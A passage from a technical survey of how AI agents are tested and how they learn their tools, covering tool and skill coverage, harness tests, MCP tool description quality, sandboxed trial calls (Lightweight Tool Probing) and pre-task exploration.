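Real tasks use some tools more often than others. Most requests to the booking agent probably involve `search_rooms` and `create_booking`, and few involve `report_fault`. Two sets of tests could therefore both have 80% tool coverage but cover very different shares of real tasks. A set that missed only `order_catering` and `report_fault` would cover nearly every task, while one that missed `create_booking` would cover almost no request for a new booking.

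To replace the random draw with real tasks, developers need to know which tools each task requires, and benchmarks often do not list them. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, encountered this problem when they compared giving agents a written business procedure all at once with giving it one step at a time. They counted a run as compliant if the agent called at least half of the expected tools. By this standard, giving one step at a time raised the share of compliant runs for all four models, including from 95% to 99% for Kimi K2.5. When they required every expected tool, giving one step at a time lowered Kimi's share from 89% to 83%.

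Schabert and Peters also tried to infer the required tools from successful runs. They compared giving the agent the whole procedure with giving it one step at a time, and each method looked better when they inferred the required tools from its own runs. They therefore could not tell from the data which method led agents to call all the tools they needed.

A correct answer also does not show that the agent used the right tools. In tasks on vetting business customers where the agent had the whole procedure at once, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that fell short of the one-half standard. Like AgentAssay, this measure covers only which tools the agent called, not the arguments or whether the agent used the results.

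### Weighting tools by frequency and cost

Tool coverage gives every tool the same weight, but agents use some tools far more than others. *GenericAgent* (2026) reports that four tools accounted for 92% of the calls in its recorded runs of Claude Code, which offers dozens. The tasks in *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark with 220 tools from 36 servers, also require general-purpose servers, such as those for search and files, more often than others.

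Ordinary code coverage in software testing has a similar problem because it treats all test goals as equally important. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) describes a method called Productive Coverage that addresses this. Developers reacted positively to it, and their tests measurably improved.

For an agent, one option is to weight each tool by how often the agent calls it and by how much an error would cost:

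weighted coverage = Σ<sub>covered</sub> *f*<sub>*i*</sub>*c*<sub>*i*</sub> ÷ Σ<sub>all</sub> *f*<sub>*i*</sub>*c*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is tool *i*'s share of calls and *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is how serious an error with it is. The next table applies this to two test suites for the booking system, using invented numbers. Suite A's testers did not want to cancel real meetings or order real food, while suite B's concentrated on actions with consequences.

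| Tool | Share of calls | Cost of an error | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_rooms` | 30% | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| `create_booking` | 25% | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| `get_booking` | 10% | 1 | Yes | No |
| `list_bookings` | 8% | 1 | Yes | No |
| `find_employee` | 8% | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| `change_booking` | 6% | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| `get_room` | 5% | 1 | Yes | No |
| `cancel_booking` | 4% | 20 | No | Yes |
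| `order_catering` | 3% | 30 | No | Yes |
| `report_fault` | 1% | 1 | Yes | No |
| **Unweighted coverage** | | | **80%** | **60%** |
| **Weighted by frequency** | | | **93%** | **76%** |
| **Weighted by frequency and cost** | | | **56%** | **94%** |

Including the cost of errors in the weights moves suite B from behind suite A to far ahead of it. This reversal does not require extreme costs. If errors in cancelling and catering cost the same, suite B overtakes suite A once each costs about three and a half times as much as an error in a simple lookup.

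Weighting tools by call frequency alone can also reverse the ranking of two test suites. A suite that tested only `search_rooms` and `create_booking` would cover 20% of the tools but 55% of the calls, while one that tested the other eight tools would cover 80% of the tools but 45% of the calls.

The company needs the weights most when an agent is newly connected, but the agent then has no record of calls to base them on. The company has to estimate the frequencies instead, perhaps from how its staff use the same software. Staff records may remain useful after release, because a tool the agent never finds has an observed frequency of zero, and weights based on the agent's own calls would hide the gap.

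### Skill coverage

An agent can also leave parts of its written guidance unexercised. Agent skills are a form of procedural memory, consisting of reusable documents with instructions for a kind of task. Tan, Huang and Sun (2026), in *Skill Coverage*, measured how much of this guidance a benchmark exercises. Their method has four steps:

1. People extract the testable instructions from a small random sample of skills. These serve as examples for a language model.
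2. The model reads each skill and proposes constraints in the form "When [condition], the agent shall [behaviour]". It leaves out background and version information.
3. People check the proposals against the skill, merge duplicates and split any constraint that contains several instructions.
4. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, compares each constraint with the trajectory and labels it "not covered", "Pass" or "Fail".

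For example, one constraint requires the agent to use Excel formulas when it adds calculated values to a spreadsheet. If the agent never adds such a value, the constraint is not covered. If it does, the label is Pass when it writes a formula and Fail when it calculates the value in Python and pastes in the result. Both labels count as covered because the run tested whether the agent follows the constraint.

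In June 2026, Tan and colleagues applied the method to SkillsBench, a benchmark with 87 tasks and 202 associated skills, from which they extracted 4,283 constraints. They tested five combinations of harness and model, with three runs per task.

| Harness and model | Tasks solved | Skill coverage | Failed tasks solved after emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 53.26% | 43.60% | 30.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.87% | 38.66% | 18.1% |
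| OpenHands, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.23% | 45.51% | 15.8% |
| OpenHands, GLM 5.1 | 37.55% | 41.64% | 8.6% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.95% | 43.73% | 7.0% |

More than half of the instructions went untested in every combination, and the agents that solved the most tasks did not consistently have the highest coverage. Small differences in coverage between the agents mean little because the model that assigned the labels was less consistent with people than people were with each other. On a sample of 359 cases, the model agreed with people about whether a constraint was covered 88.58% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 98.05% of the time.

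Individual runs that solved their task tended to cover more constraints (50% to 61%, depending on the agent) than runs that failed (42% to 48%). The sizes of these figures are doubtful, because two of the agents have overall coverage below both ranges, which is impossible if all the figures come from the same set of judgments. Coverage is also weak evidence of compliance, since even in successful runs the agents violated or omitted about 27% of the instructions that applied.

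The last column of the table comes from an experiment that used the Fail labels. When an agent had failed a task and broken a relevant instruction, Tan and colleagues rewrote the skill to emphasise that instruction, without adding new information, and ran the task three more times. On average across the five agents, 16.0% of the attempts to recover failed tasks succeeded.

Some of these successes are probably due to chance, as the researchers acknowledge. An agent that solves a task half the time will, after failing it once, solve about half of the reruns even if the skill stays the same. Three reruns give a steadier average but do not remove this effect, because the researchers selected tasks that had already failed once. They would have needed to rerun the same tasks with the original skills to measure how much the emphasis contributed.

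### Tests of the harness

The harness can mishandle even a correct tool call. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) examines the developers' own tests for ten open-source agent systems, including OpenHands, OpenClaw and Kimi Code. It focuses on code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a tool call, chooses the tool and passes on the arguments.

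On average, the tests ran 44.27% of the lines in this code and 41.18% of its branches (the paths a program can take at a decision). Line coverage ranged from 5.39% for RD-Agent to 92.83% for Kimi Code, whose developers had written reusable helpers that imitate model responses and tool results.

The researchers also examined 700 randomly chosen branch conditions, points where model output helps decide what the program does next. The tests exercised every outcome for 25.57% of them, some outcomes for 24.57% and none for 49.86%. Full coverage was highest for conditions that handle tool calls, at 38.18%, compared with 17.65% for error recovery and 14.29% for coordinating the agent's work. An agent in unfamiliar software is likely to meet more errors than usual, so it may depend heavily on recovery code that developers have seldom tested fully.

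A test can run a line of code without detecting a fault in it. To measure this, Xiong and colleagues used mutation testing, in which a program makes small changes to the code and checks whether any test then fails. The tests detected 33.60% of these changes on average. For about another quarter of the changes, the tests ran the changed code but still passed.

The harness of Browser Use, an agent for operating websites, was supposed to remove passwords and other secrets from its saved history. It removed them from simple lists but not from lists inside other lists. A test with a simple list would have run the faulty function and passed.

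Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, which uses GPT-5-mini to write tests for code that existing tests miss. It gives the model guidance on what valid messages and states look like inside the harness. On 250 past bugs that no test at the time had exposed, its tests caught 43, while the best existing tools caught 2. A version without the guidance caught 15. HarnessTester also found 88 previously unknown bugs, and developers have confirmed 69 of them.

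The number of bugs found increased much more than coverage did. In a separate comparison, HarnessTester added roughly twice as much coverage as either the version without guidance or the best existing tools. Realistic inputs and suitable checks probably explain much of the remaining increase in bugs found. HarnessTester still missed 207 of the 250 bugs, even though the researchers told it which functions or classes contained them.

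### Coverage and failures in use

Developers have not agreed on how much coverage an agent needs to count as adequately tested. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, report that practitioners instead rely on methods such as choosing unusual cases, sampling trajectories, grouping similar requests and setting an acceptable failure rate. Practitioners make these judgments separately for each project, so testing is difficult to compare across projects. Huo and colleagues list a formal standard as an open problem and say it must account for variation between runs. Dai, Openja and Shin (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, found that 157 open-source agent projects mainly checked basic functions and restricted high-risk actions, which gave only partial protection.

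*Silent Success* (2026) describes a study of conventional software in which Inozemtseva and Holmes examined 31,000 test suites for five Java systems. They found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and the ability to detect faults after controlling for the number of tests. Larger suites tend to have higher coverage and find more faults, so a comparison that ignores suite size makes coverage look more important than it is.

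Tests written by language models show a similar pattern. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that the correlation between coverage and detecting real bugs was typically below 0.2 among test suites written by the same model. The correlation was stronger when comparing suites from different models, perhaps because a model that is good at writing tests both reaches more code and checks results better.

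The quality of the checks can matter more than coverage. Hamidi (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, studied more than 6,000 faulty programs written by language models. Generated tests often triggered a fault without detecting it, and detection rates were often near zero. A similar test for the booking agent would call `create_booking` with a `duration` of 60 and check only that the system accepted the call.

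*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) measures how well tests cover the prompt a model used to write the code. Test suites with higher prompt coverage found more faults, even after the researchers accounted for the number of tests. This suggests that agent developers might learn more by measuring coverage of users' needs than by counting tools, but the experiment tested generated code, not agents in use.

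For agents, the link between coverage and failures remains largely untested. Bhardwaj proposes that a test suite with higher coverage on all five measures will detect at least as many faults on average, and cites AgentAssay's experiments as support. Those experiments recorded differences in length, cost and speed between models. In a later comparison of testing methods, the agents passed every test, so the comparison could not show whether coverage predicts falls in the pass rate. Experiments with deliberately introduced faults are still in preparation.

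In the other agent studies, Tan and colleagues compared skill coverage with success on a benchmark, and Xiong and colleagues compared ways of generating tests for the harness. Neither study measured tool coverage before release and then counted failures among users. A study that did both would need many agents with similar amounts of testing, because a company that tests more tools may also take more care in other ways.

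Until someone carries out such a study, a coverage figure is most useful for finding gaps. The tests provide no direct evidence about a tool they never called, and a tool they did call may still fail with other inputs or in combination with other tools. For the booking company, the names of the two untested tools are more useful than the 80% figure, because the company can use them to decide whether to test `cancel_booking` before a user asks the agent to cancel a meeting.

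## What tool descriptions leave out and what a trial call shows

A tool's input schema lists the arguments, their types and which are required. That is enough to write a call the system will accept, but four other kinds of information are often missing. The table gives an example of each from the booking system and shows where a developer could put it under the July 2026 rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026).

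| Missing information | Example | Where a developer could state it |
|---|---|---|
| Return format | Whether `slots` lists free or occupied times | Output schema (optional) or free text |
| Precondition | The room must be free, or the request joins a waiting list | Free text |
| Side effect | Cancelling a meeting also cancels its catering | Free text or annotations (optional) |
| Source of an input | `create_booking` needs the number that `find_employee` returns | Free text |

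The last row matters whenever one call depends on another. A shop's server might offer `create_basket`, which returns a `basket_id`, and `add_item`, which requires one. The protocol treats this identifier as an ordinary string, so the schema of `add_item` doesn't show that the agent must create a basket first. *Contract2Tool* (2026) proposes adding preconditions, effects and risk levels to schemas for this reason.

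Tool annotations could warn an agent about side effects, but under the Model Context Protocol, clients should not trust annotations unless they trust the server. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a test world in which every tool is labelled by its effect (none, reading, writing or destroying). A rule about effects can carry over from calendar tools to shop tools only if the model's input includes these labels, and by default it does not.

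Gaps in tool descriptions are common. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, checked descriptions of media and finance APIs. Only 11.6% explained what the tool returns, 9.9% gave limits on argument values, and 0.3% named the tool that supplies an input. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, examined 856 tools on 103 MCP servers and judged that 56% of the descriptions did not state the tool's purpose clearly. In one example, the description of a share-price tool mentions "start" and "end" but does not name the arguments or give a date format. An agent asked about a single month therefore uses the `period` argument and downloads several years of prices.

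### The study of 10,831 MCP servers

The largest survey comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*. They collected 10,831 public MCP servers in March 2025 and published their analysis in February 2026. GPT-4o-mini compared the tool descriptions with the code behind them, and the researchers sorted the problems into 18 types under four dimensions of quality:

- **Accuracy.** The description matches the code. In 3,449 cases, it gave an argument the wrong meaning.
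- **Functionality.** The description makes clear what the tool does and when to use it. In 2,972 cases, it did not mention when to use the tool.
- **Completeness.** The description covers arguments, return values and side effects. In 3,093 cases, it did not describe the return value, and in 773 it omitted side effects.
- **Conciseness.** The description contains nothing superfluous. In 2,904 cases, it included irrelevant details.

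The paper presents some of these counts as numbers of servers and others as numbers of tools, so they can't be reliably converted into percentages. Its most prominent figure is that 73% of the servers have repeated tool names, such as `read_file`. This is a weak sign of poor documentation, because the protocol calls for unique names only within a server and leaves the client to distinguish between servers, for instance by adding a prefix.

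Wang and colleagues then tested how each dimension affects an agent's choice of tool. For ten types of server, they wrote descriptions that were good or poor on one dimension and left the code unchanged. GPT-4o-mini chose a tool for each of 1,000 requests, which ranged from "Read file" to a full account of the user's problem. They replaced the tool names with random identifiers so the model could choose based only on the descriptions.

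| Dimension | Chosen with a good description | Chosen with a poor one | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 17.8% | 6.2% | 11.6 |
| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% | 8.8 |
| Completeness | 14.3% | 8.4% | 5.9 |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% | 1.5 |

The paper reports all four differences as statistically significant, but if each rate is based on 1,000 requests, chance could easily explain the difference for conciseness. Completeness mattered more for detailed requests (8.3 points) than for very short ones (3.6 points).

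In a second test, the researchers improved the description of one of five real servers that did the same job, then had the model choose among them. It chose the improved server 72% of the time overall, and between 65% and 81% of the time in each of the ten groups. The researchers compare this with 20%, the share each server would get if the model chose evenly. Comparing it with the same server's share before the rewrite would have been more informative, since the model may already have preferred that server.

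Both tests end when the model has chosen a tool. If five servers do the same job, the user may gain nothing from the choice. The tests also cannot measure the harm from a missing return format, because that harm comes after the call, when the agent has to interpret the response.

### Rewriting the descriptions

Hasan and colleagues had language models fill in the missing parts of tool descriptions, then measured agents' task success on MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real MCP servers. The success rate rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points across combinations of model and subject area. The agents also took 67% more steps, and performance fell in about a sixth of the cases. Shorter versions of the new descriptions often did as well as the full ones, and leaving out the usage examples did no measurable harm.

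A model that rewrites tool descriptions can add only what it can infer from its input. Guo and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to infer as much as possible from a tool's schema and old description. Most early training examples included records of successful and failed calls. Most later examples left these records out, so the model had to learn which warnings a description usually needs. It could then rewrite a new tool's description without anyone calling the tool.

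With the new descriptions, GPT-4.1 solved 44.6% of the multi-step requests in StableToolBench, a benchmark of web APIs, compared with 33.5% with the original descriptions. Most of this gain did not require the special training, since GPT-4.1 solved 41.5% with descriptions from a language model that was only prompted to follow general documentation guidelines. On single-step requests, the trained model's descriptions raised the rate only from 59.2% to 60.7%, and the prompted model's descriptions raised it to 61.6%.

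The rewriting model may invent limits that the server does not enforce. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this but did not measure how often it happens. For an API that rates how walkable a place is, the model added that latitude must lie between −90 and 90, which is true of any latitude. It also added that the `transit` argument accepts only the text "1" and not "true". That may be correct, but only a call or the provider's own documentation can confirm it. The experiment also relied on trial calls because some of the benchmark's schemas did not match the servers, so an agent first called the tools to find and correct the errors.

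### Learning from use in OpaqueToolsBench

When a description contains almost nothing, the agent has little to infer from. Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH*, built a benchmark of such tools in February 2026. Some have simple behaviour that nobody has documented. Others, such as search engines, behave in ways that even their makers could not describe fully. The benchmark has three environments:

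- **BFCL-Opaque** uses simple functions from BFCL, such as one that fetches the weather. The researchers gave them meaningless names and removed the documentation. Easier versions keep either the text description or the argument names.
- **Chess** has the agent choose which of several chess engines will suggest the next move. The engines differ either in strength or in the phase of the game they are good at, and the agent does not know how.
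- **BrowseComp Domains** consists of difficult research questions. Each search tool covers one part of a document collection, without a label for which part.

ToolObserver improves tool descriptions by alternating between two steps. The agent attempts tasks with the current descriptions, and then an editor model reads the trajectories and revises the descriptions. For chess and search, the agent attempts training tasks, and the editor is told whether each attempt succeeded. The editor keeps only the rules that appear in several batches of trajectories. BFCL-Opaque has no training tasks, so the agent practises on the test task itself, without seeing the answer, until the editor has no more changes to make.

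In the hardest version of BFCL-Opaque, GPT-5 solved 80% of the tasks with ToolObserver and 44% with Play2Prompt, an earlier method that tests each tool separately and used 7.5 times as many tokens for exploration. When GPT-5 had text descriptions of the tools but no information about their arguments, it initially solved no tasks because it kept calling the tools without arguments. ToolObserver raised this to 86%, close to the 95% GPT-5 achieved with complete documentation.

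Trial and error was less effective for the more complex tools. When the chess engines specialised in phases of the game, GPT-5 chose the best engine for 23.5% of moves at first, 40.1% with ToolObserver and 64.4% with accurate descriptions. When the engines differed in strength, ToolObserver raised the share only from 24.9% to 29.1%, while accurate descriptions raised it to 100%. One call to an engine returns a legal move in a clear format, but the agent would have to compare many games to find out how strong the engine is.

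GPT-5 needed an average of 3.4 rounds of revision per task on BFCL-Opaque, so the 80% is not a first-attempt success rate. Extra rounds do little harm when the functions look up the weather, but in a live booking system each one could create a real booking.

### How Lightweight Tool Probing works

*Lightweight Tool Probing*, a November 2026 paper by researchers at Ant Group, moves the trial calls to a separate copy of the software and makes them before any task. The method has four stages:

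1. **Probing.** The model reads the tool descriptions and proposes things to find out, such as what a tool requires, what it changes and how to recover from an error. It then makes trial calls in a sandbox, an isolated copy that the researchers can reset. On BFCL, it had 80 episodes, ten for each of eight domains, and each began from a fresh state. It saw no test tasks or correct answers.
2. **Storing.** Each record contains the tool, the call, the raw response and a short note by the model on what it observed. The collection of records, called the bank, then stays fixed.
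3. **Retrieving.** Before each step of a real task, a program looks for records of the tools the agent can currently use. It ranks them by the words they share with the conversation and adds at most three to the context, with a limit of 1,800 characters in total. A caution explains that all the values come from the sandbox.
4. **Acting.** The agent uses the records as examples of format. It obtains identifiers, such as booking numbers, from its own calls to the live system.

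Retrieval needs no extra model calls. The program uses the short note only to find the record, then gives the agent the raw response, because a summary might drop the field name or date format that the next call depends on.

In the booking system, a stored response from `get_booking` might show a start of 14:00, an end of 15:00 and a `duration` of 4. An agent can work out from this that the unit is 15 minutes. A stored response from `search_rooms` would be less useful, because it would show that `slots` contains pairs of times but not whether the room is free or occupied at those times. The model could find this out in the sandbox by booking a room and searching again, but it would record the answer in the note, which the agent never receives.

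The method also withholds every response that reports an error, so that the agent does not copy a failed call. As a result, the agent may not learn from the bank about a precondition that appeared only in an error message.

### Three gaps between seeing a tool and using it well

The paper divides failures to learn about a tool into three gaps. Each concerns one fact that annotators specified in advance, such as that a `read` function needs the handle (a temporary identifier) that `open` returns. The letters stand for events: the agent sees the tool's description (*D*), investigates the fact with a trial call (*I*) and obtains usable evidence of it (*Q*). Later, a task gives the agent an opportunity to apply the fact (*O*), and the agent uses it correctly (*U*).

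Never investigated: *G*<sub>1</sub> = 1 − Pr(*I* | *D*)

Investigated without usable evidence: *G*<sub>2</sub> = 1 − Pr(*Q* | *I*)

Evidence not used: *G*<sub>3</sub> = 1 − Pr(*U* | *Q*, *O*)

Suppose the descriptions raise ten such facts. The model investigates eight and gets usable evidence for six, so *G*<sub>1</sub> is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%, and *G*<sub>2</sub> is 2 ÷ 8, or 25%. If later tasks offer 30 chances to apply those six facts and the agent acts correctly in 24, *G*<sub>3</sub> is 6 ÷ 30, or 20%.

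The remedy depends on which gap is large. More trial calls would reduce *G*<sub>1</sub>, while better-designed calls would reduce *G*<sub>2</sub>. If *G*<sub>3</sub> is large, the agent already has the evidence, and more calls would help little. But *G*<sub>3</sub> does not measure how much the evidence helped. The agent might have acted correctly without it, or the harness might never have put it into the context.

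### Scoring a trajectory by hand

The paper's experiments use another set of measures, which grade how much of a task the agent carried out. Annotators, starting from a language model's drafts, list the task's requirements. Each requirement that the user has already mentioned then faces three tests, and it can pass a later test only if it passed the earlier ones:

- **Response:** a suitable call received a response that was neither empty nor an error.
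- **Argument:** that call also met the constraints that the annotators can check directly, such as the right date.
- **Binding:** every argument the annotators listed also has support in the trajectory, either as a fixed value or as a reference to the output of an earlier call.

If *N* is the number of requirements, the scores are

*R* = responses obtained ÷ *N*

*P* = requirements that also pass the argument test ÷ *N*

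*B* = requirements that pass all three tests ÷ *N*

so *B* ≤ *P* ≤ *R*.

Suppose a user asks the booking agent to find a room for eight on 14 April, book it from 14:00 to 15:00, order eight coffees for the meeting and report a broken projector. The agent searches correctly but books the room with a `duration` of 60, and the system returns booking number 181. The agent then orders the coffees for booking 118, which belongs to someone else, and doesn't report the projector.

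| Requirement | Response | Argument | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a room for eight on 14 April | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Book it for one hour | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Order eight coffees for that booking | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Report the projector | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | ***R* = 3/4** | ***P* = 2/4** | ***B* = 1/4** |

The coffee order passes the argument test because the item and quantity are right, but it fails the binding test because the booking number did not come from the agent's own booking.

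A real BFCL task shows a similar difference. A version of the small model Qwen3-8B had to set a travel budget in dollars. Without the bank, it looked up the exchange rate but entered the 15,400 pounds without converting it, and scored 1, 0.5 and 0.5. With the bank, it entered 22,000 dollars, and all three scores were 1.

An agent can get full marks and still fail. In another task, an agent bought ten shares before the user had given a quantity and later corrected the order. It scored 1 on all three measures but failed. The scores also separate success from failure better in weaker models. For Qwen3-8B, a randomly chosen successful run had a higher *P* than a randomly chosen failed run about 86% of the time, counting ties as half. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figure was 66%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

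### Gains, costs and broken tasks

On 800 multi-turn tasks from BFCL, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 41.75% without the bank and 49.75% with it. With the bank, it used 1.09 times as many tokens in total, including 8.18 million for preparation. The ratio is this low because the preparation was spread over 800 tasks. At the same rates, an agent with only 100 tasks would use about 1.6 times as many tokens as one without the bank. A second bank took 5.14 million tokens.

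In three repetitions of the experiment with this second bank, the average success rate rose from 37.04% to 43.33%, a gain of 6.29 points (95% confidence interval 4.17 to 8.42). This is probably a better estimate than the original 8 points, which came from a single run in each condition. GLM-5.3 gained about 4 points over three repetitions, and Qwen3.5-397B gained 1.6 points in a single run.

To rule out tasks the models had seen in training, the researchers also tested the method on 400 tasks written after they submitted the paper and sealed before any run. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 6.17 points on these tasks and Qwen3-8B 6.50. The new tasks were much easier for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which solved about 83% of them without the bank and 89% with it, so the bank removed over a third of its failures.

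On AppWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate rose from 13.3% to 20.9%. But Edy and colleagues' agent solved 80.6% of AppWorld tasks with the same model and no memory. The harnesses must differ greatly, and the gain might be smaller in a better harness.

Although the average improved, some individual tasks got worse. In the first BFCL experiment, the agent solved 121 tasks only with the bank and 58 only without it. Some of these reversals are surely due to chance. *P* rose by an average of 0.165 on the 121 tasks and fell by 0.225 on the 58. In one of the 58, Qwen3-8B with the bank copied a file, then moved to another directory and could no longer find a file it had to compare.

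The records may also interfere with a model that no longer needs them. The researchers trained four small models on successful trajectories from agents that had used the bank. All four did better than models trained on ordinary trajectories for the same tasks. When the researchers also gave each trained model its own bank, three did 3 to 5 points worse.

The breadth of the trial calls clearly mattered. With half as many episodes, a bank that covered all eight domains kept 55% of the gain, while one that covered only four kept 14%. The goals the model set for itself mattered less, since trying functions at random kept 83%.

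### Raw responses and rewritten documentation

Two of the rival methods in the BFCL experiment rewrite the documentation. EasyTool condenses the existing text into short instructions without trial calls, while Play2Prompt revises the text after trying the tools.

| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens, relative to no method |
|---|---|---|
| No added information | 41.75% | 1.00 |
| Lightweight Tool Probing | 49.75% | 1.09 |
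| EasyTool | 48.38% | 2.02 |
| Play2Prompt | 46.13% | 2.31 |

The difference in accuracy between Lightweight Tool Probing and EasyTool is not statistically significant, and two further runs did not show a clear difference either. Lightweight Tool Probing's advantage is therefore its lower cost. Trial calls are also not always necessary, since BFCL's tools have usable documentation and a clearer version of it helped about as much as real responses. EasyTool has much less to work with when the documentation is nearly empty. On the chess tasks in OpaqueToolsBench, it barely changed which engine GPT-5 chose.

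A separate experiment tested which part of the records helps. The researchers kept the same trial calls and changed only the text the agent received, cutting every version to the same length. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by DeepSeek-V4-Flash on BFCL and by Qwen3-8B on the 400 new tasks.

| Text added to the context | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.04 | 36.42 |
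| Calls without their responses | 36.42 | 38.92 |
| Records of other tools | 38.25 | 39.50 |
| The documentation again | 38.69 | 40.00 |
| Calls with raw responses | 40.00 | 43.00 |
| Faithful summaries of the records | 40.17 | not tested |
| Usage instructions based on the records | 40.56 | not tested |
| Short notes written during probing | not tested | 35.67 |

The responses added 3.6 points over the calls alone for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 4.1 for Qwen3-8B. But about half of Qwen3-8B's gain also appeared when the agent just saw the documentation a second time, so part of the benefit may come from a timely reminder.

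Careful summaries and instructions did as well as the raw responses, so the format seems to matter less than having called the tools and kept the details. Raw responses take less compute because they need no second pass by a model, and they avoid the risk of a poor summary. Poor summarizing may explain why the short notes did not help.

### When the sandbox differs from the live system

The method needs a sandbox that the model can change freely, that someone can reset, and that responds like the live system. Benchmarks meet these conditions easily because the sandbox can run the same code as the tasks. A company that buys its booking software from a supplier may have no test copy, or one that differs from the real system in important ways. If the test copy contains only five employees, `find_employee` may always return one match, while a search for Maria Lopez in the live directory returns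 several people with that name. If the supplier has disconnected the caterer from the test copy, a trial order won't show the real confirmation or the charge.

To test one such difference, the researchers renamed every identifier in the bank and ran Qwen3-8B twice on 200 file-system tasks. The success rate changed by half a percentage point, which is within the range of chance. The agent evidently did not depend on the sandbox's own names and numbers.

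The researchers did not test a change in how the tools behave, which is the more serious risk. A record from before an update might show a `duration` of 4 for a one-hour meeting, although the live system now counts in minutes. Xu, Yin and colleagues found that agents with outdated experience did worse than agents with none, and a fixed bank could have the same effect. The researchers suggest probing the affected tools again, at ten episodes per domain, but someone must first notice the change.

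A company without a sandbox could limit trial calls to tools that only read data. The agent cannot reliably identify these tools from their descriptions, because annotations are optional and may be wrong. Someone who knows the software would have to mark them. The agent could then learn what `search_rooms` and `get_booking` return, but it would have no experience of `create_booking`, `cancel_booking` or `order_catering`, where a mistake would do the most harm.

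## Exploring an environment before the first task

Lightweight Tool Probing gives an agent raw responses from earlier trial calls. Another option is to let an agent explore the environment freely and write notes on what it finds. Ye and colleagues call their version Explore-then-Act, and it has three stages:

1. The agent receives a budget of steps but no task. Its instructions are to try different actions and observe their effects.
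2. When the agent stops or runs out of steps, it writes a summary, covering for instance what each action requires and which attempts failed.
3. The harness adds the summary to the context of an agent that now receives a task. This can be the same model or another one.

Without a task, the agent has no goal to rush towards, which removes the usual reason for premature exploitation. But it must decide for itself what is worth learning. In the booking system, it could use its whole exploration budget searching for rooms and never learn that `duration` is measured in quarter-hours.

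### Exploration checkpoint coverage

To measure how much an agent discovers, Ye and colleagues give each environment a list of *M* checkpoints, *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c*<sub>*M*</sub>. A checkpoint is a place, an object or an action that works. Exploration checkpoint coverage (ECC) is

ECC = (1 ÷ *M*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> 1[*c*<sub>*i*</sub> covered]

where the bracket equals 1 if the agent covered the checkpoint and 0 if it did not.

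Suppose a simulated bedroom has ten checkpoints: three places (bed, desk, drawer), three objects (book, mug, pencil) and four actions (taking the book, taking the mug, opening the drawer, closing it). An agent that goes to the desk, takes the mug and stops has covered three of the ten (the desk, the mug and taking the mug), so its ECC is 30%.

One program writes the checkpoints from the simulator's internal state, and another searches the trajectory for matching text. No person or language model has to judge the exploration, so ECC can also serve as a training reward.

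ECC has no checkpoint for limits that the agent discovers through failure, such as being able to carry only one object, because the program lists only actions that work. It also scores the trajectory rather than the agent's summary, so a discovery counts even if the summary omits it. A company that buys its software usually cannot read the software's internal state, so someone would have to write the checkpoints by hand.

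### What seven explorers found

In May 2026, Ye and colleagues let seven models explore three text environments for up to 100 steps each: ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments) and TextCraft (making items from recipes the agent has to discover). Qwen3-4B, a small model, then performed the tasks with and without each explorer's notes. The table gives averages over the three environments.

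| Explorer | Checkpoints covered | Change in Qwen3-4B's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |

Qwen3-4B solved 23.4% of the tasks without notes, and Claude's notes raised that rate by more than a third. In ScienceWorld, its success rate more than tripled, from 5.2% to 16.9%.

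Some agents stopped exploring too soon. GPT-4.1, for example, used between 25 and 51 steps on average, depending on the environment. But LLaMA3.1-8B used nearly all its allowed steps in ScienceWorld and still covered only a third of the checkpoints, so a larger budget would probably not have helped it much.

The harm from the small models' notes is less certain than the benefit from Claude's. Most of the losses were under two points, which could be chance in a single comparison. All 15 results for these models (five explorers in three environments) were negative, but the five in each environment share one baseline, so a lucky baseline run would make all five look bad.

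It is also unclear how much of Claude's advantage came from coverage, because each explorer wrote its own summary and a stronger model probably writes more useful ones. Having one model summarise all the trajectories would have separated the two effects.

### Rewarding exploration in training

Training only for task success lowered Qwen3-4B's coverage from 28.5% to 18.8% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 22.2% to 12.6% (last two rows of the table). In one bedroom, a task-trained agent looked around once and then stopped exploring. Its summary contained only general knowledge about households and a remark that it needed to explore.

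Ye and colleagues therefore mixed two kinds of practice, which they call interleaved training. The model makes eight attempts from the same starting point, and each attempt receives a reward *R*. Training then makes an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage over the group:

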